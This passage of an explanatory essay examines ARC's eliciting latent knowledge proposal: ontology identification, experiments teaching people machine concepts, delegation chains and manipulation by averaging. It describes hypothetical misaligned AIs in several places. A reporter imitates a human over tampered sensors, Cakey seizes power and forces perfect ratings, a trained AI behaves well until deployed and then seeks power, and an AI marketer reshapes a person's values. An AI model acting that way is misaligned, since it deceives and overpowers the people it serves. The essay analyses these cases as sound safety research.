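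The demand that a reporter handle border cases is the hardest to limit, because "good" and "manipulated" are ordinary words too. A reporter that applied every ordinary word correctly in every possible situation would also judge outcomes and recognise manipulation. Ten years before ARC's work, research on carrying an AI's goals over from one model of the world to another came close to requiring this.

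### Ontology identification and the half that ARC set aside

ARC knows of no earlier account of the problem than de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), written at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). De Blanc considers an agent with a utility function, a rule that gives a value to each state of the world as the agent models it. If the agent replaces its model with a better one, the old states may not exist in the new model, in which case the agent's goal is no longer well defined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

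His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Although the agent now has a better picture of the world, it can't tell which states it should aim for.

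The designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever theory it holds. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the designers care about the outside world, and any signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate. The owner of the SmartVault would not want a goal defined by camera images for the same reason.

De Blanc instead translates the goal, a utility function over the states of the agent's old model, into the new model. He looks for a map that takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states, weighted by that distribution. To choose this map, he pairs it with a map in the other direction and tries to make each model simulate the other as closely as possible. If the agent translates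 a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there and translates back, the result should match the new model's direct prediction. The two models should also agree about what the agent will see. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses how poorly one probability distribution approximates another, and picks the pair of maps with the smallest total.

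He tried this on an agent in a corridor that it believes has four squares. The agent can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the method matched the new squares to the old ones as follows:

| New square | Old square it maps to |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
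| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The goal carries over, since the right end gets a value of 1 and every other square gets 0. The middle square is a border case. If the original goal had been to stand on the second square, the new middle square would have been worth about half as much as the new second square. That ratio comes from the structure of the two models and may not match what the designer would have wanted.

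De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, says it works only for a certain class of models, and notes that it would take too much computation for large ones. Christiano and colleagues add an objection that concerns narrow elicitation. If someone has tampered with the sensors in state X so that the world looks to people like state Y, a map that sends X to Y reproduces the person's expectations exactly. It therefore scores better under the method than a map that sends X to "a situation in which the sensors look like Y", and De Blanc's procedure would give the human simulator's answer. So a good score for mutual simulation doesn't guarantee a correct translation, even in the plain cases.

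Researchers at MIRI published further statements of the problem under the name ontology identification, and ARC asks readers who find its problem important to give these researchers much of the credit. They wanted to translate goals that people define in their model of the world into goals an AI can use in its model, and they often hoped to cover the unfamiliar states that ARC leaves out. ARC works with a fixed model trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network step by step to reduce its error, whereas De Blanc's agent changes its model as it learns. ARC regards this as mostly a difference of framing. ARC is also less confident that the inside of a trained network looks like what people usually call a world model.

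ARC considered calling its report "narrow ontology identification". After talking to other researchers, including some at MIRI, it decided that its focus was different enough to need a new term, "eliciting latent knowledge", which would also mean more to people in machine learning. ARC also found ontology identification hard to define precisely, because there is no sharp line between an AI that learns a model of the world and reasons with it and an AI that does something more complicated. But it saw a drawback in the broader term, because eliciting latent knowledge probably requires solving many other difficulties too, so ontology identification might be more productive to work on.

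Separate research on model splintering addresses the part that ARC left out. Model splintering is the problem of carrying a reward function, the rule by which an AI scores outcomes, from one model of the world to another. It starts from a partial translation between the two models, which Christiano and colleagues say is already enough for the narrow problem. They therefore call model splintering "in some sense" the other half of ontology identification. With strawberries, the narrow half is to find which of the AI's internal patterns correspond to the strawberries that everyone agrees on. The other half is to use that knowledge to decide how an AI rewarded for strawberries should score the fruit it built from atoms.

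A mistake in this second half is a failure to extend a concept or goal the way people would want, so checking the facts may not reveal it.

### The same two words in value learning

Christiano had earlier used "ambitious" and "narrow" to describe approaches to value learning, the problem of getting an AI to learn what people want. In ambitious value learning, an AI learns what a person wants in the very long run, well enough to keep pursuing it if the person died tomorrow. Along the way, it might take steps quite unlike any the person would have chosen. In narrow value learning, an AI learns the smaller aims the person is pursuing now, such as making an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone.

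Value learning is about what people want, and whether it is narrow or ambitious depends on how far-reaching the goal is. Elicitation is about what a model knows, and the distinction depends instead on whether people understand the question and whether the facts would settle it. "Will anybody be alive in a thousand years?" is a narrow question even though it concerns the distant future, at least in futures where it is clear who counts as alive. Conversely, an AI with the modest task of making an appointment may run into a borderline case, such as whether a call at dinner time counts as an inconvenience.

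Ambitious elicitation overlaps most with ambitious value learning in requiring the AI to judge outcomes. To judge any future correctly, an AI would have to know what ambitious value learning tries to find out, or something very close to it. An AI could meet the other four requirements without having learned anything about anyone's long-term values. Warnings about influence are a partial exception, because they depend on what the person would reject.

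### Teaching people a machine's concepts

Researchers have made the most experimental progress on teaching. They first needed a way to test whether the teaching had worked, because a listener can learn nothing from a fluent explanation. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests that a person who has learned a machine's concept should be able to predict how the concept applies to new examples. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) draws on Donald Michie's older classification, in which a weak learner gets better at predicting, a strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols, and an ultra-strong learner also teaches it to people, who can then use it. The paper's strongest test is whether scientists taught by an AI can solve problems they couldn't solve before.

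*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) provides a way to measure this. One group of people briefly studies examples of a task, and another briefly studies the machine's explanation. Both groups then work on new cases without looking back at what they studied. The effect of the explanation is the second group's average score minus the first group's, and it must be positive for the machine to count as ultra-strong.

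The best-known attempt to teach people something beyond existing human knowledge comes from chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, studied AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred in a position with worse lines that it had considered. Let zₜ⁺ be the network's activity t moves into the preferred line, and zₜ⁻ its activity at the same point in a worse one. They looked for a direction v with few non-zero entries such that

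v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻

at every move t, so that the preferred line always has at least as much of the concept. They reversed the inequality for concepts that AlphaZero seemed to be avoiding.

This produced many candidate concepts. Schut and colleagues tested whether each could be taught to a "student", an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't yet have the concept. They trained the student on positions that illustrated the concept and checked whether it then chose AlphaZero's move in other such positions. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. A novelty test then removed 27.1 percent of the rest, keeping only concepts that patterns from AlphaZero's games could express better than patterns from human games could.

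The human pupils were four leading grandmasters, each of whom had won a world championship title of some kind. They first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
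|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles per round for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. If so, the group went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, and the fourth player gained one puzzle. Everyone improved, but the numbers are small and the puzzles varied in difficulty. All four players saw AlphaZero's calculations, so we can't tell how much they would have improved from practice alone. The scores may also understate what they learned, because in the last round the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

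One concept combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where it provoked a pawn advance, then retreated it to a natural post. The advance weakened Black's position enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to that post. He understood the point of the detour after seeing the calculations, and his score on this concept rose from zero of four puzzles to two of four. The teaching failed with another concept, which favoured space over material. The player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in a puzzle afterwards.

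Schut and colleagues gave the grandmasters no names or definitions for the concepts and relied on their ability to generalise from examples, so a person can apparently pick up part of a machine's concept before anyone can put it into words. But the experiment doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, since the researchers had discarded nearly all the candidates that a machine student couldn't learn from examples. It also depended on AlphaZero's judgement in chess being far better than any person's, which nobody doubts, whereas the owner of the vault has no such assurance about the predictor's reporter.

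*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) does have a comparison group. Groups of people passed on what they had learned about a task over several generations, and some groups began with machine players that had discovered a better strategy, deliberately accepting some losses. The groups that began with machines earned more than all-human groups in the first generation, which could learn directly from the machines, and still earned more in the fourth, though the estimated advantage in reward fell from about 405 to 229. This is good evidence that people can keep passing on a machine's discovery after contact with the machine ends, though people can express "accept some losses on purpose" in words they already have.

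Explanations in words have a mixed record. In the experiment in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, explanations written by language models were not yet enough to teach people a strategy for choosing which examples to learn from.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim think part of the problem is vocabulary. They expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines outperform people, and they propose inventing words for the concepts humans lack. They concede that a long enough description in existing words might express any concept, but they compare this to describing a house every time one wants to mention it. A new word also has to name a concept the learner is able to grasp, which is why world-class players were good students for AlphaZero.

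As a demonstration, the researchers made a word for what the language model Gemma counts as a good answer. Gemma wrote several answers to each of many requests and scored them. The researchers then added a new word to its vocabulary and adjusted only the numbers that represent this word, so that a request containing it would lead to the high-scoring answers. When asked for a response that was extremely "good" in this sense, Gemma produced answers that it scored at 3.8 out of 5 on average. For "extremely not good", which it had never seen in training, the average was 3.2. Gemma refused one such request for a tiramisu recipe, and it often scored refusals lowest. A person can learn something about Gemma's standards by using the word and reading the results, but the experiment did not measure whether anyone did.

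In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for Gemma that stood for seven simple properties of answers, such as being short, flattering or wrong. On average, using the word closed 92 percent of the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training examples. They then had Gemma answer a questionnaire about each word, had a stronger model condense its answers into a description, and replaced the word with that description. The descriptions closed 83 percent of the gap on average, although the one for a word that made Gemma overuse "like" closed only 32 percent. So a model can often describe a concept that it has learned only from examples.

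But a description that works on a model may be useless to a person. When asked for synonyms of a word that meant "answer in a single sentence", Gemma gave "lack". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average response shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median response from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. Replacing a word with its description therefore tests whether the description has the same effect on a model, but gives little evidence of whether a person would understand it. Most of the concepts in these experiments were also familiar ones that the researchers had chosen. The nearest to an alien concept was "more probable according to a stronger Gemini model". Gemma produced such answers 67 percent of the time when given a new word for the concept, compared with 28 percent when given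 only a few examples.

How much a model could teach us depends on how its concepts differ from ours. Christiano and colleagues describe an AI that thinks in terms of a deeper physics, and another that predicts society from principles about the spread of ideas, without representing any individual person's beliefs. Both would have something definite to teach. ARC worries most about a messy mismatch, in which a model's thinking doesn't divide into anything people would recognise as an abstraction and may have no short explanation. The chess concepts were single directions in a network, and the researchers kept them because another network could learn them quickly. They are about as far from a messy mismatch as a machine's concepts can be.

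## The argument that narrow answers are enough for safety

Christiano and colleagues argue that plain facts may be all that people need from an AI in order to deploy it safely. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Keeping people safe is like guarding the diamond. An AI may know whether it has succeeded when people can't see for themselves.
2. While the world is going well, it is clear whether people are alive, healthy and happy. If this becomes unclear, something has already gone wrong.
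3. People who stay safe and have room to grow wiser can settle the hard questions about what they want later on.
4. So people can score an AI's plans today using only ordinary facts about what would happen to them.
5. Narrow elicitation supplies those facts, so it is enough to guide a powerful AI safely.

ARC says only that there is "a good chance" that narrow answers are enough for safety, and it advises most readers to focus instead on the narrow version's merits as a starting point for research. In one place it says narrow answers are enough to deploy powerful AI safely, but in another it says only that they are enough to provide an acceptable goal for such an AI to pursue. In a talk on the work, Christiano said that eliciting knowledge in the most straightforward cases would go "much of the way" towards safe deployment, so other work may still be needed.

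The argument also assumes that somebody has built a reporter that gives honest narrow answers. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based on behaviour alone can guarantee an honest agent. Their theorem concerns whether people can get such a reporter, not whether its answers would be enough.

The discussion *How is ARC planning to use ELK* explains how ARC would use the answers. ARC hopes to train AI systems on how much people like the actions the systems propose. If people knew everything the AI knew, this would be ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings. Elicitation is for cases where people know less than the AI. A participant in the discussion adds that the more elicitation does, for instance by making sure that people understand the answers, the simpler the rest of the plan can be. A narrow reporter makes the rest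 of the plan more complicated because people must work out for themselves how to evaluate the facts, and ARC's proposal for doing that relies on people in the future.

### Choosing who decides next

Since a narrow reporter's answers don't cover how good a plan's consequences are, ARC proposes that people judge only what happens to them in the near future, and use this judgement to pick who decides next. By default, a person would pick her future self, one day later, because she trusts people very similar to her. She could also pick someone else, for example if she was about to die or thought the other person was wiser.

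Suppose Rosa's AI is choosing whether to lock her front door tonight or leave it open for a grocery delivery. She asks the reporter about many of the predictor's possible versions of the coming day, and counts how often she eats and how often an intruder hurts her. She adds 10 points for each meal and subtracts 200 for each injury. The numbers are invented, but ARC's illustration also involves a locked door and a missed meal.

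| | Door locked | Door unlocked |
|---|---|---|
| Meals by tomorrow evening | 2 | 3 |
| Chance of injury | 1% | 10% |
| Points for meals | 20 | 30 |
| Expected points lost through injury | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 18 | 10 |

Rosa prefers to hand the decision to the Rosa who spent the night behind a locked door. That Rosa then picks the next person to decide, from all the futures the AI is considering. Suppose that by then she has had a stomach ache, and a doctor has told her that her appendix needs to come out. A day in hospital scores terribly by today's standards, because she gets no meals and ends up with a wound. Tomorrow's Rosa has talked to the doctor and chooses the hospital anyway. Today's Rosa can't ask her, so the AI has to predict what she would say.

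Her choice leads to another person, who chooses in turn, and so on. After many rounds, the chain reaches people who have had years to think about questions Rosa can't answer today, such as whether an alien form of life has moral value. The AI then chooses what to do about tonight's door by predicting how much the last person in the chain would like each option. In a more realistic version, everyone in the chain would choose a successor and also help judge the futures, and both judgements would become more refined as the chain went on.

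Rosa is choosing between ranges of possible people, because nobody knows exactly who she will be tomorrow. If nine out of ten possible Rosas slightly prefer one successor and the tenth strongly objects, someone has to decide how to combine their preferences. ARC says such questions are not straightforward but expects them to have answers. It presents the procedure as an illustration of why narrow elicitation may be enough, but does not insist that the procedure is precise or even desirable as it stands.

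The example also shows a limit to the comparison with the diamond, which is safe as long as nothing happens to it. A score that counted only meals and injuries might lead to Rosa being locked in every night and eventually kept indoors for life, where she would be unlikely to grow wiser. She can improve the score by adding plain questions about whether she could have gone out if she had wanted to, whom she talked to, and whether anyone stopped her from reading something. These are as narrow as questions about meals, so the comparison still holds, but a person can be badly off in many more ways than a diamond can be stolen.

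### When an unclear case is a warning

ARC can ignore borderline cases only if good futures don't depend on them. In an ordinary city, people rarely disagree about who is alive. They would start to disagree if altered copies of the residents' minds ran on computers, but by then somebody would have done something drastic to the residents. ARC concludes that an AI does not need to answer correctly in such cases, because an acceptable plan would never lead to them.

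In an unclear case, however, neither answer is clearly wrong, so a narrow reporter may simply say that the altered residents are alive and healthy. To learn that something is wrong, people need to ask another question whose answer is clear, such as "Has anyone replaced their brains?" They could also ask why the residents seem well, since a narrow reporter must not answer "because they went on living normally" if it knows that is false.

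Changes that people choose are a harder test. Suppose a man with a failing memory asks for a brain implant, and over ten years of further operations it takes over most of his remembering. His friends may disagree about whether he is healthy, and philosophers about whether the man who had the first operation is still alive. Yet he asked for every operation, understood the risks and is pleased with the results, so the answers to such questions can be unclear even when nothing has gone wrong.

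Unclear cases are much easier to find for "happy" than for "alive" or "uninjured". A student who spends an exhausting month preparing for an exam she cares about may be neither clearly happy nor clearly unhappy, even if her life is going very well. ARC's claim is most convincing for being alive and uninjured, and least convincing for being happy.

The argument would still hold under the weaker claim that there is always some good plan that avoids the unclear cases, even if not all of those cases are bad. An AI could care for the man by ordinary means and leave the decision about the implant to him. He could then look at his possible later selves without deciding whether they count as "healthy". He might ask whether the surgeons told him the truth about the risks, whether he still recognises his children, and whether anyone pressured him to agree. He can then use the answers to decide how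 much he trusts the person he would become.

People would sometimes die because of this caution, for example if only a radical treatment works and everyone is waiting for more clarity. ARC acknowledges part of this drawback by listing, among its assumptions, that we would accept a future in which AI mostly waits for later people to work out what is good, and until then does only the basics, as people understand them now.

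Some decisions can't be postponed until people know more. Suppose a company can already create digital minds, and nobody knows whether they suffer. People have to either allow the company to create them or forbid it before they know the answer. Keeping options open will often favour the more cautious choice, since the company can create the minds later, but this is already a judgement about which mistakes are worse.

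### Asking about futures that never happen

At most one of Rosa's two nights will take place, so real events will never settle questions about the other. This hardly matters for simple physical outcomes, because the reporter can answer questions about a predicted version of events whether or not it comes true. The owner of the SmartVault likewise judges plans before anyone carries them out.

Choosing a delegate requires more complicated questions. ARC's example is, roughly, "How would I answer question Q next week if you took action A₁ now and action A₂ later?" Christiano and colleagues say it is unclear whether people can reasonably expect an AI to answer this. They are hopeful because they think any agent that plans far ahead must consider such possibilities anyway, at least implicitly.

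An implicit treatment may not be enough. An AI could use a rule of thumb to predict that Rosa will be hungry next week without working out anything else about her week. It would then have no detailed prediction of that week for the reporter to describe. ARC expects the AI to predict the delegates' opinions with similar rules of thumb, and leaves a careful analysis for later work.

Such questions become harder when the AI has to reason about others who are also making choices, such as rival AIs or future copies of itself. ARC considers it fairly plausible that this problem will remain open after someone solves narrow elicitation. That is a large exception to the claim that narrow elicitation is enough, at least if people use it the way ARC describes.

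Delegates may also wish that the AI had acted differently in the past. Suppose tomorrow's Rosa has no food for the night, and the AI can no longer get her any. Choosing a successor won't help her, because she will be hungry that night whichever one she chooses. She wishes the AI had made a different decision the day before. An AI that is supposed to keep her safe should take this wish into account today, but ARC says doing so introduces "significant complexities".

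People also need to think of the right questions. Even an honest reporter may wrongly say that the diamond is in the vault if the predictor has stopped representing it. This could happen under a plan that permanently feeds the sensors the pictures they would have shown had the AI done nothing, because the real diamond then no longer affects any picture. The owner could still find out by asking whether anyone has tampered with the sensors.

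Now suppose that the plan involves building a second AI, more capable than the predictor. The predictor can't foresee what the second AI will do, but it can foresee that the picture will stay normal, much as a beginner at chess can foresee losing to a grandmaster without knowing the moves. It may not know whether anyone will tamper with the sensors, so this time the owner needs to ask whether the plan involves building an AI that could tamper with them.

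Every question in these two cases is narrow, so honest answers to all possible narrow questions might be enough for safety, even if answers to the questions people actually ask are not. ARC would give people help finding the questions that matter. For instance, two powerful AI systems could debate which person Rosa should delegate to, and each could question the reporter to support its predictions. A debater that noticed the second AI would have a reason to mention it. But safety would then also depend on the debate working.

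### Staying safe among rivals

Rosa's AI could keep her safe and still leave her with no say in the future, if other AIs had taken control of everything she might want to use. ARC therefore wants the AI to acquire "flexible influence", such as money and other resources that people can later use for whatever they decide they want. It assumes that an AI can do this relatively easily while keeping people safe and reasonably happy. Christiano calls the general idea "strategy stealing". If an AI with harmful goals has a good strategy for gaining influence, an AI that serves people should be able to copy it and hold the influence on their behalf.

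How much safety sets an AI back depends on whether the resources it requires grow with the AI's total resources. Suppose two AIs start with equal resources and can each increase them by 10 percent a year, but only one protects people.

| Cost of protecting people | Protective AI's share of the total after 50 years |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| Each year, 1 percent of what it started with | about 47% |
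| Growth of 9 percent a year instead of 10 | about 39% |

A fixed cost for food and shelter would matter less as the AI grew richer. Permanently slower growth would be more serious, because the AI's share of total wealth would keep falling. An AI may well grow more slowly for as long as it has to wait for people's approval, obey laws that its rivals ignore, or turn down profitable but dangerous projects. Its rivals could also threaten the people it protects, and it would find it harder to threaten a rival that cares about nobody.

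ARC's reply mostly concerns whether the AI could work out what to do. If no AI can gain lasting influence over the future, Rosa's AI does not need to either, and can concentrate on the near term. If a rival AI can gain such influence, an equally capable AI can reason about power in the same way. It can safely assume that people in the distant future won't want to be powerless, so it does not have to predict in detail what they will want.

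ARC gives a similar reply to the worry that no AI could follow such a long chain of delegates. A power-seeking AI faces much the same problem, because it has to plan for future copies of itself, which will gather resources for later copies, and so on. The only extra work for Rosa's AI is to understand what the people around it mean by "safe" and how they want to change. ARC expects that people can get good outcomes from an AI that is as smart as its rivals, reasonably competent at reasoning about people, and honest about the futures it predicts.

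This is a good answer to the worry that the protective AI would not know how to compete, but it does not show that protecting people takes few resources. That assumption is as much about economics and security as about AI, and a perfect reporter would not make it true. A reporter that was expensive to run could even make things worse, though ARC's conditions for a solution are meant to rule that out.

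### A good goal and an AI that pursues it

ARC's argument is about *outer alignment*, the problem of giving an AI a good goal. Getting training to produce an AI that really pursues that goal is a separate problem, called *inner alignment*.

Its illustration is an imaginary AI called Cakey, which training rewards with a score from 1 to 10 for the taste of its cakes. Once Cakey is clever enough, it seizes power and sets up a surveillance state in which everyone must give its cakes a 10 for the rest of time. Christiano and colleagues hope to get Cakey's skills without training an AI to maximise the score, in roughly four steps:

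1. Search for instructions that would allow a person with AI assistance to make cakes as good as Cakey's.
2. Use elicitation to make sense of the instructions. The most helpful one might be to run a certain physics simulation, and elicitation would reveal which features of the simulation correspond to people being alive.
3. Have the assisted person score predicted futures by whether people stay safe, keep their options open and can leave the final decisions to later people.
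4. Train a new AI to get good scores.

ARC thinks much of the plan's difficulty lies in the second step, though it acknowledges many possible problems with every step. It also believes the person doing the scoring would need only "very mundane and unambiguous facts". These might include whether a complicated factory that AIs are building in Tanzania will make tiny drones designed to kill everyone, an example ARC uses elsewhere of something people must know.

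ARC says that even carrying out this plan perfectly would not remove the danger. The new AI might score well throughout training only because this serves some other goal, then seek power once deployed. ARC hopes that elicitation methods would help with this too, because both problems involve getting training to favour an honest model over another that scores just as well. Until someone shows that they do, narrow elicitation is at most enough to define an acceptable goal, and safe deployment also requires a solution to inner alignment.

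Nate Soares of MIRI focused his criticism on this gap in a 2022 post on why he thinks most research plans avoid the hardest part of the problem. He expects a "sharp left turn", a stage at which an AI's abilities quickly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour does not. He compares this to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who had more offspring, but people invented birth control once they became intelligent enough.

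Soares thinks that even building an AI that turned as much of the universe as possible into diamond would be an enormous advance. Diamond is just carbon atoms in a certain lattice, so a clearer goal would be hard to find. Yet he thinks researchers have basically no idea how to build an AI that would keep pursuing this goal after its abilities had grown rapidly. If he is right, having clear facts about whether people are safe does not help much, because nobody could reliably direct a very capable AI towards keeping them safe. This objection is strong because Soares still predicts disaster after granting ARC an honest reporter and a sensible way of scoring futures.

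Soares also doubts that the reporter would stay reliable. As an analogy, he imagines scientists scanning the brains of our ancestors throughout their evolution. Their tools work well for a long time, and they learn to read hunger and much of vision, but the tools stop working once the animals invent language and abstract mathematics. An AI might also gain many of its new abilities outside the training process, as humans gained much of theirs through culture, and the developers might not be able to correct it in time. A reporter that kept up with these changes would have to be very capable itself, and the developers would need some way to keep it honest.

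Soares warns that he has probably misunderstood the plans he criticises, and his description of ARC's plan does differ from ARC's own. He imagines a reporter that gives the alarm when the AI begins to think about deceiving people, whereas ARC mainly wants to ask about things like diamonds. His doubts about the reporter also concern whether anyone can solve narrow elicitation, not whether a solution would be enough. He argues from analogy and doesn't describe a particular way of thinking that an AI might adopt and show why a reporter would fail to follow it, as ARC's builder-breaker game would require. His point about directing an AI towards a goal also depends on the sharp left turn, so it is less convincing to anyone who doubts that such a turn is coming. But ARC accepts that, even without one, a good goal can fail to produce a safe AI.

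### Trusting the people who come later

Rosa trusts tomorrow's Rosa because the two are similar. After many such steps, she may be handing the decision to someone she would hardly recognise, although no single step looked alarming. She can still ask plain questions, such as whether the later Rosa would harm her children. But if the later Rosa has changed her religion or stopped caring about her country, Rosa can learn from the reporter only that this happened and what was said in the conversations leading up to it, not whether her judgment improved or worsened.

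Small risks also add up, so a chain of handovers can be unsafe even when each one looks safe. Suppose each daily handover has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going irreversibly wrong. Over 10,000 days, or about 27 years, the chance that at least one does is about 63 percent. To keep the total below 5 percent, the daily risk would have to be less than about 1 in 195,000. This calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes that nobody ever notices and corrects a mistake, when people often regret their decisions and change course.

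ARC agrees that small errors could send the process "off the rails", but considers this risk essentially inevitable. People already make choices every day that affect who they will be tomorrow, and their hope of eventually reaching good conclusions depends on the same series of handovers. They can be just as cautious about change with an AI's help as without it. Someone who doesn't trust the process can delegate to a machine instead. ARC's priority is that people who prefer to change slowly don't lose out to those who don't.

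The comparison with ordinary life is fair but limited, because people don't ordinarily search through huge numbers of possible tomorrows for a favourite. Picking the most appealing candidate can favour people with hidden flaws. ARC notes this danger and suggests that delegating to a range of people may sometimes be better than delegating to one.

Another doubt concerns the human values at the start of the chain. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad argue that humanity's moral record gives little reason to think that aligning AI with human preferences would prevent a catastrophe rather than cause one. They also discuss evolutionary debunking arguments, which hold that natural selection shaped at least some of our values in a way that undermines our reasons for trusting them. Their paper is about alignment in general, but the point also applies to ARC's proposal, because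 if our values are unreliable, so are the preferences we would use to choose our successors.

ARC's procedure can also preserve bad values. A slave owner in 1800 might have asked whether he would be alive, well fed and unhurt tomorrow, received honest answers, and chosen a successor who still owned slaves. He would probably have avoided choosing any version of himself who had spent the evening with abolitionists. For simplicity, ARC describes the procedure for one person, and says the discussion applies almost word for word to an AI that acts for a group, a company or a government. But narrow answers do not determine who belongs to the group, and the slaves' meals and injuries would count only if the owner cared about them or the AI acted for them too.

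A participant in *How is ARC planning to use ELK* raises a related problem about desires people wish they didn't have. Some people also truly want to hurt others to get ahead. An AI that gave these people what they want now might make those desires permanent. Delegation leaves more room for change, because a later person can reject what an earlier one wanted. The amount of room depends on whether the people in the chain let themselves hear arguments that might change their minds.

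ARC's answer to all such doubts is that there is nobody better to ask than these later people, who can build whatever tools they need, including other kinds of AI, and can change over many generations. If they can't work out what is good, ARC sees no real hope of anyone doing so. That is a strong reply to anyone who wants to settle the hard questions now, since people today have the same flaws and less time to think. But ARC also assumes that the people in the chain are basically reasonable. An AI could make that assumption false by giving them new powers faster than they can learn to handle them, or by searching for futures they will approve of.

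## Manipulation that narrow answers cannot reveal

In ARC's delegation procedure, Rosa compares possible versions of tomorrow by asking plain questions about what happened to her. Christiano and colleagues concede that the answers can't tell her whether everything is going well. Tomorrow's Rosa could be fed, unhurt and free to go out, and still have been manipulated. She might spend an evening with a man who cleverly talks her into a position she wouldn't really endorse, or who upsets her in a way that affects her conclusions for years. A more exotic danger is a virus that barely changes her behaviour in the short term but eventually changes her values completely.

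A narrow reporter can tell whether Rosa is safe in a given future or only looks safe. But it may answer "chance" when she has no explanation of her own, so it can't distinguish "noise in the environment" from what ARC calls "a clever plan that works for reasons you don't understand".

### An advertisement that takes five years to work

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the problem with a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible to exist. The marketer carefully chooses a ten-second advertisement, which a woman named Rosa watches. Five years later, she decides that paperclips are great and devotes her time to making them. When she looks back over how she reached this view, she can't find anything wrong.

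The danger is greater if an AI takes its goals from Rosa's later conclusions, as ARC proposes. Once Rosa loves paperclips, she will say that everything turned out very well. An AI whose goals depend on that verdict has no reason to warn her about the advertisement and may even have a reason to show it to her.

Rosa could ask whether anyone chose the advertisement for its effect on her. The honest answer would be "yes", but the same is true of most advertisements. She could also ask whether the marketer foresaw her devotion to paperclips. The answer may be clear if the marketer is a person who predicted it in a memo. But if the marketer is an AI that found the advertisement through a search nobody can follow, it may be unclear whether the AI "foresaw" anything in her sense of the word.

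Looking for abnormal causes, as ARC later proposed for the vault, may not help either. Rosa may see the advertisement, remember a little of it and slowly change her mind, as people normally do. The only unusual thing is that somebody searched through many advertisements for one that would have this effect.

ARC doubts that the methods it was exploring could produce a reporter ambitious enough to reveal manipulation, so it looked for a solution that doesn't involve asking the reporter about manipulation.

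### Averaging over a thousand advertisements

ARC's idea works only if this kind of manipulation is rare unless someone aims for it. Few advertisements would turn Rosa into a paperclip enthusiast, and the marketer can find one only by working out the long-term effects of many. Before she watches anything, Rosa doesn't know how advertisements interact with her values, so she has no strong preference between them and would be equally willing to delegate to any future Rosa who had watched one. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose consulting all of these Rosas and averaging their verdicts.

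Suppose there are 1,000 advertisements that Rosa finds equally acceptable, and only number 617 makes her love paperclips. Five years later, each possible Rosa scores two futures from 0 to 100. In one, the world's factories make little but paperclips, and in the other, life goes on much as it does now. The numbers are invented. The 999 Rosas who saw other advertisements give the paperclip future 5 points and the ordinary one 80, while the Rosa who saw number 617 gives them 100 and 5. The averages are:

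- paperclip future: (999 × 5 + 1 × 100) / 1,000 = 5.095
- ordinary future: (999 × 80 + 1 × 5) / 1,000 = 79.925

An AI that consulted only the Rosa who had seen advertisement 617 would prefer the paperclip future by 100 points to 5. An AI that uses the averages prefers the ordinary future, whichever advertisement Rosa watches. It gains nothing by showing her number 617, and it has a reason to stop anyone else who plans to. Rosa doesn't need to know how the advertisement works, or even that anyone manipulated her. She only needs to know that she would end up doing something that most of her equally acceptable future selves would dislike.

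The result depends on how the AI combines the scores. On a scale from 0 to 100, one Rosa in 1,000 can change an average by at most 0.1 points. If the scale had no upper limit and the converted Rosa gave the paperclip future a million points, its average would rise to about 1,005 and that future would win. If the AI used the median (the middle score) instead, the result would still be 5.

A marketer could also make one future more attractive than the others, for example by offering a free lunch with advertisement 617. Rosa would then prefer the future in which she watches that advertisement, so if the AI averages only over futures that look equally good, it may have just one left. To fix this, the AI would have to consider futures in which the other 999 advertisements also come with a free lunch, even though nobody has offered that. ARC says only that formalizing its idea raises many complications,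 and this appears to be one of them.

Averaging also discounts good influences. Suppose Rosa could spend an evening in 1,000 ways, and in just one of them a friend convinces her, with a sound argument, that she has been underpaying her staff. The other 999 Rosas never hear the argument and see nothing wrong with the wages. The average would discount what she learned from her friend just as it discounts the advertisement's effect on her. Rosa can avoid this by deciding beforehand that she wants to hear this friend's views on how she runs her business, because she then no longer considers the evenings equally good. But she has to know which friends to trust, which the method can't determine. This is a serious problem for a plan that relies on people becoming wiser, since they often learn from arguments they didn't know they needed to hear.

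### When only one atmosphere keeps people sane

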